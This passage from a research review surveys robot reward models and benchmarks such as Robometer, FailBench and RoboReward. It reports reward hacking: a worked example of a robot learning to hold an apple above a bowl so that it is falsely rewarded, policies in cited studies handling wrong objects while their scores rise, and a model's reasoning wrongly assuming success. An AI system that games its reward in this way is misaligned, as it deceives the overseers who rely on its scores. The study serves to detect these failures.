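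The manufactured failures seem to account for much of this. When the smaller version was trained without them, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But on the RoboArena videos, where the failures occurred naturally, the error was about the same with them (0.81) as without (0.80). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single robot platform, is too narrow to teach a model about other robots. Another possible reason is that the model partly learned to recognize the procedure used to make the training failures, which also produced the test failures outside RoboArena.

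Lee and colleagues then used the larger version to train a real robot arm on two new tasks. The arm started with a policy that rarely succeeded and received a reward at the end of each attempt. The table shows the arm's success rate after training.

| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel (%) | Opening a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
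| RoboReward | 50 | 80 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |

Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so the gap between RoboReward (10 successes) and the person (15) on the toy task could be partly chance. RoboReward's lead over Gemini (2) is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Robometer: progress at every frame

A single grade doesn't show which part of an attempt went well. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates, for every frame, the progress so far and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, the model also predicts which one better achieves the goal. Its training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts.

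For a successful demonstration with T frames, the correct progress at frame t is simply t/T. A failed attempt has no such label, because its progress may go up and down. Robometer learns from failed attempts through pairwise preferences, but nobody has to judge the pairs. A program builds them so that the answer is known:

- A successful attempt is better than a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video that matches the sentence is better than a video of some other task, which gets a progress of 0 throughout.
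- A demonstration is better than a copy of it with part of the video played backwards.

The training loss is the sum of losses for progress, completion and preferences. Both videos in a pair are reduced to eight frames so that the model can't use a video's length as a clue to its quality.

Robometer's rewards ranked attempts 14 per cent better on average than those of the best earlier models, and were 32 per cent better at telling successes from weaker attempts. In the researchers' robot learning experiments, Robometer led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

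The formula t/T equates progress with time. Suppose a demonstration of picking up a cup takes ten seconds, and the arm spends the first six reaching for the cup. The model learns that the task is 60 per cent complete before the robot has touched anything. A robot that reaches for the cup and misses may therefore earn much of the reward. The backwards videos are meant to teach the model that progress can be lost, but a cup slipping from a gripper doesn't look like a reversed video of a cup being picked up.

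### The same goal in other words

A robot reward model should ignore differences in wording between sentences that state the same goal, unlike in the flight game, where a customer's wording was evidence. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models do this, using 2,390 videos of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases, about nine per video. The paraphrases changed the word choice, the sentence structure, or how the sentence expressed the action and the goal.

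Rewording the written goal while keeping the video the same often changed the progress score substantially, and sometimes changed the verdict from failure to success or the reverse. The changes grew as the wording moved further from the original. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly were not reliably less sensitive to rewording.

Rewording an instruction can greatly change how often a robot policy succeeds. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Cui, 2026) reports that one policy always succeeded when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

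An unstable score harms training most when it changes the ranking of the attempts, for example when a good attempt drops from 5 to 2 while a poor one stays at 3.

Jeung and colleagues found that models trained specifically as reward models were much more stable across paraphrases than general ones. But a model can be stable by ignoring the sentence, so stability has to be measured alongside accuracy. The paraphrases also need checking, as Jeung and colleagues did. *D&A* (2026) uses a smaller test of 14 tasks, each worded ten ways. Gemini 3 Flash wrote nine of the ten wordings, with instructions to preserve the meaning but vary the specificity. A more specific sentence may add a requirement, which could change the correct reward.

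One remedy is to train the model to give paraphrases the same score. *reWordBench* (2025) found that this made reward models for text more robust. Cui's experiments suggest it may not be enough for robots, because a policy trained on rephrased instructions still showed swings of up to 61 percentage points. Cui instead had a language model work out 10 to 20 rules for phrasing instructions and rewrite each new instruction to fit them. On 12 new tasks, this raised success by 16 to 27 per cent relative to the original wordings. This approach could also suit reward models, but Cui tested it only on policies.

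### Failures that look like successes

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked the simpler question of whether the robot succeeded. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots and two in simulation. Slightly more than half of the attempts were failures, and three quarters of those failures had happened naturally. They gave 13 models the instruction and the recording of each attempt.

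Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognizes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77.

One source, REFLECT, consists of 30 scripted failures, so any "success" there is false. The table compares the two measures for some of the models.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, other 13 sources | False successes on REFLECT (%) |
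|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 43 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 70 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.62 | 100 |
| RoboFAC 7B | 0.51 | 0 |

The REFLECT figures are rough. In a second run with different settings, Gemini's rate was 43 per cent instead of 60. RoboFAC's perfect record is also weak evidence of accuracy, because it calls nearly everything a failure. On a test set from its developers' own data, it rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

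The test included five models that researchers had trained to judge robot attempts, among them RoboReward, Guardian and RoboFAC. All five did worse than the general models they were built from, some only slightly. RoboReward scored 0.62, against 0.68 for its starting model. Even on clips from its own benchmark, RoboReward scored lower than Gemini 3 Flash, 0.71 to 0.86. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model's grades can be close to correct on average and still fall on the wrong side of the line between success and failure. The scores suggest that training on one collection of failures may not help a model judge others.

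The models did well when an object's movement showed whether the task had succeeded, and badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks that depended on contact.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning Gemma generated before its answers. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's output describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, the output raises the question of whether a toy is in a drawer or only at the opening, leaves it unanswered, and concludes that the robot succeeded. The researchers describe a tendency to assume success unless something proves otherwise. They read these examples informally and from a single model, so the tendency may be less common in other models. Longer reasoning didn't seem to fix the problem, because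 Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

### Why false successes do more harm in training

When a laboratory uses a model to grade finished attempts, marking a failed attempt as a success makes one result wrong, and the laboratory can correct the total if it knows roughly how often this happens. In training, the robot repeats whatever earned a reward, so one such mistake can lead to many more.

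In a simplified example, a robot has to put an apple in a bowl. At first, 5 per cent of its attempts succeed. In another 2 per cent, it holds the apple above the bowl, which looks the same to the camera. The other 93 per cent are obvious failures. The reward model always accepts the held apple, accepts 80 per cent of real successes, and rejects every obvious failure. It therefore judges 97 per cent of the attempts correctly. After each round, the robot makes each kind of attempt more or less often in proportion to its average reward.

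| Rounds of training | Apple in the bowl (%) | Apple held above it (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 67 | 33 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 45 | 55 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 21 | 79 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 3 | 97 | 0.99 |

The average reward rises throughout, so anyone watching only that number would see steady improvement. False failures do much less harm here. If the model never accepted the held apple, every attempt after the first round would succeed, even though one real success in five would still go unrewarded.

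Errors spread randomly across all failures also do less damage than the errors in the table. Suppose a model judges both successes and failures correctly 77 per cent of the time, and the robot succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts. About 85 per cent of the rewards go to failures. But each success is still more than three times as likely to be rewarded as each failure, so the same robot would reach a success rate of 87 per cent after four rounds. The danger comes from errors that a robot can repeat. These probably include rewarding a gripper that closes just beside an object when the camera can't see the miss.

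*RoboReward*'s main measure treats grades that are too high and too low equally, so grading a 3 as a 5 counts the same as grading a 5 as a 3. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), which trains robot policies by reinforcement learning, instead calls for high precision, meaning that most accepted attempts should be real successes. The reward model must still accept enough successes for the robot to learn from.

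Training robot policies with these reward models has given mixed results. Lee and colleagues' robot arm became much better at its tasks despite an imperfect reward model, but it trained for only 6,000 steps, which could be as few as 86 attempts. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a policy against a fixed reward model could raise both the policy's success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object. (The survey and Robometer have different first authors named Liang.) The survey also cites tests on a real robot in which reward models gave too much credit to unsafe or only superficially correct behaviour that people rejected.

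### What 27 models give credit for

The survey, from November 2026, covers 114 methods and tests 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. People marked when each part of a task was achieved and when it was lost, so the researchers could check whether a model's score fell when the robot undid its work.

Scores at the end of an attempt were fairly useful. When several robots had tried the same task, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time. A random pick would be right less than half the time. The tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward ranked highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes, which is good enough to help choose training data.

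Scores given during an attempt were much less reliable. The next table shows how well some models detected moments when the task became less complete (setbacks).

| Model | Setbacks detected (%) | Reported setbacks that were real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown frames in order | 24 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown frames in order | 24 | 70 |
| Robometer 4B | 26 | 18 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 21 |
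| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B, one camera | 52 | 16 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B, several cameras | 57 | 22 |

RoboReward's figure is low partly because its five grades are too coarse to register small changes. Robo-Dopamine, which compares the scene before and after each movement, detects more setbacks but also reports many that didn't happen.

In one video, a robot that is supposed to put books back knocks over the whole shelf. Of the nine models whose scores the researchers plotted, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with a higher score than before. Robometer detected more than half of such losses of progress and did better on them than on setbacks in general, so its training on videos played backwards may have helped.

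Putting an object in the wrong place was harder to detect, because the movement looks like a success unless the model compares the destination with the written goal. On videos with wrong objects, wrong places or steps out of order, most of the models did worse than a rule that always predicts progress. This is the most worrying result for a reward learned from language, because those attempts are wrong only in that they don't match the written goal.

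### Remedies and how far they have been tested

Navasardyan and colleagues tried cropping the video. A model first marks the part of the picture needed to judge the outcome, and a second pass judges only that part. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Gemini recognized 15 of the 30 REFLECT failures with cropping, down from 17 without it. The sample is tiny, but missing more failures is a drawback in a model that will train a robot. A majority vote among the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost.

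Extra cameras helped more consistently. In Liang and colleagues' tests, they improved all five single-camera models that could take each extra view as a separate input. A poor view from the main camera plus views from two others gave better results than a good view from one camera. The held apple in the example above would probably be obvious from the side.

Another idea, from Liang and colleagues, is to give models a separate output for cases they can't judge. None of the 27 models the survey tested had this option, and many of those asked to compare two frames reported progress even when the task was completely out of view. Liang and colleagues mention one earlier model, ProgressLM, that can declare a question unanswerable. If a model used such an output during training, the robot could skip the reward for that attempt or ask a person. A related method, Reward-DAgger, already uses Robometer's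 scores to decide when to call for human help.

The survey also recommends training on more real failures and using tests that separate the state of the task from the time elapsed. Such tests can already be run on the survey's own videos, and *RoboValue* (2026) similarly checks whether a score rises after a successful correction and falls when a correction fails. The case for training on real failures is plausible but less settled. FailBench's specialized models had trained on failures, many of them manufactured, and still did worse on unfamiliar sources than the models they started from.

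The tests of cropping, voting and extra cameras all used recorded videos. A robot in training would keep producing new attempts and would tend to find whatever errors remained in the reward model. One easy safeguard is for a person to check some of the accepted attempts at intervals throughout training. In the apple example, false successes rise from a third of accepted attempts at the start to 98 per cent after 20 rounds, so checking even a handful of videos would reveal the problem.
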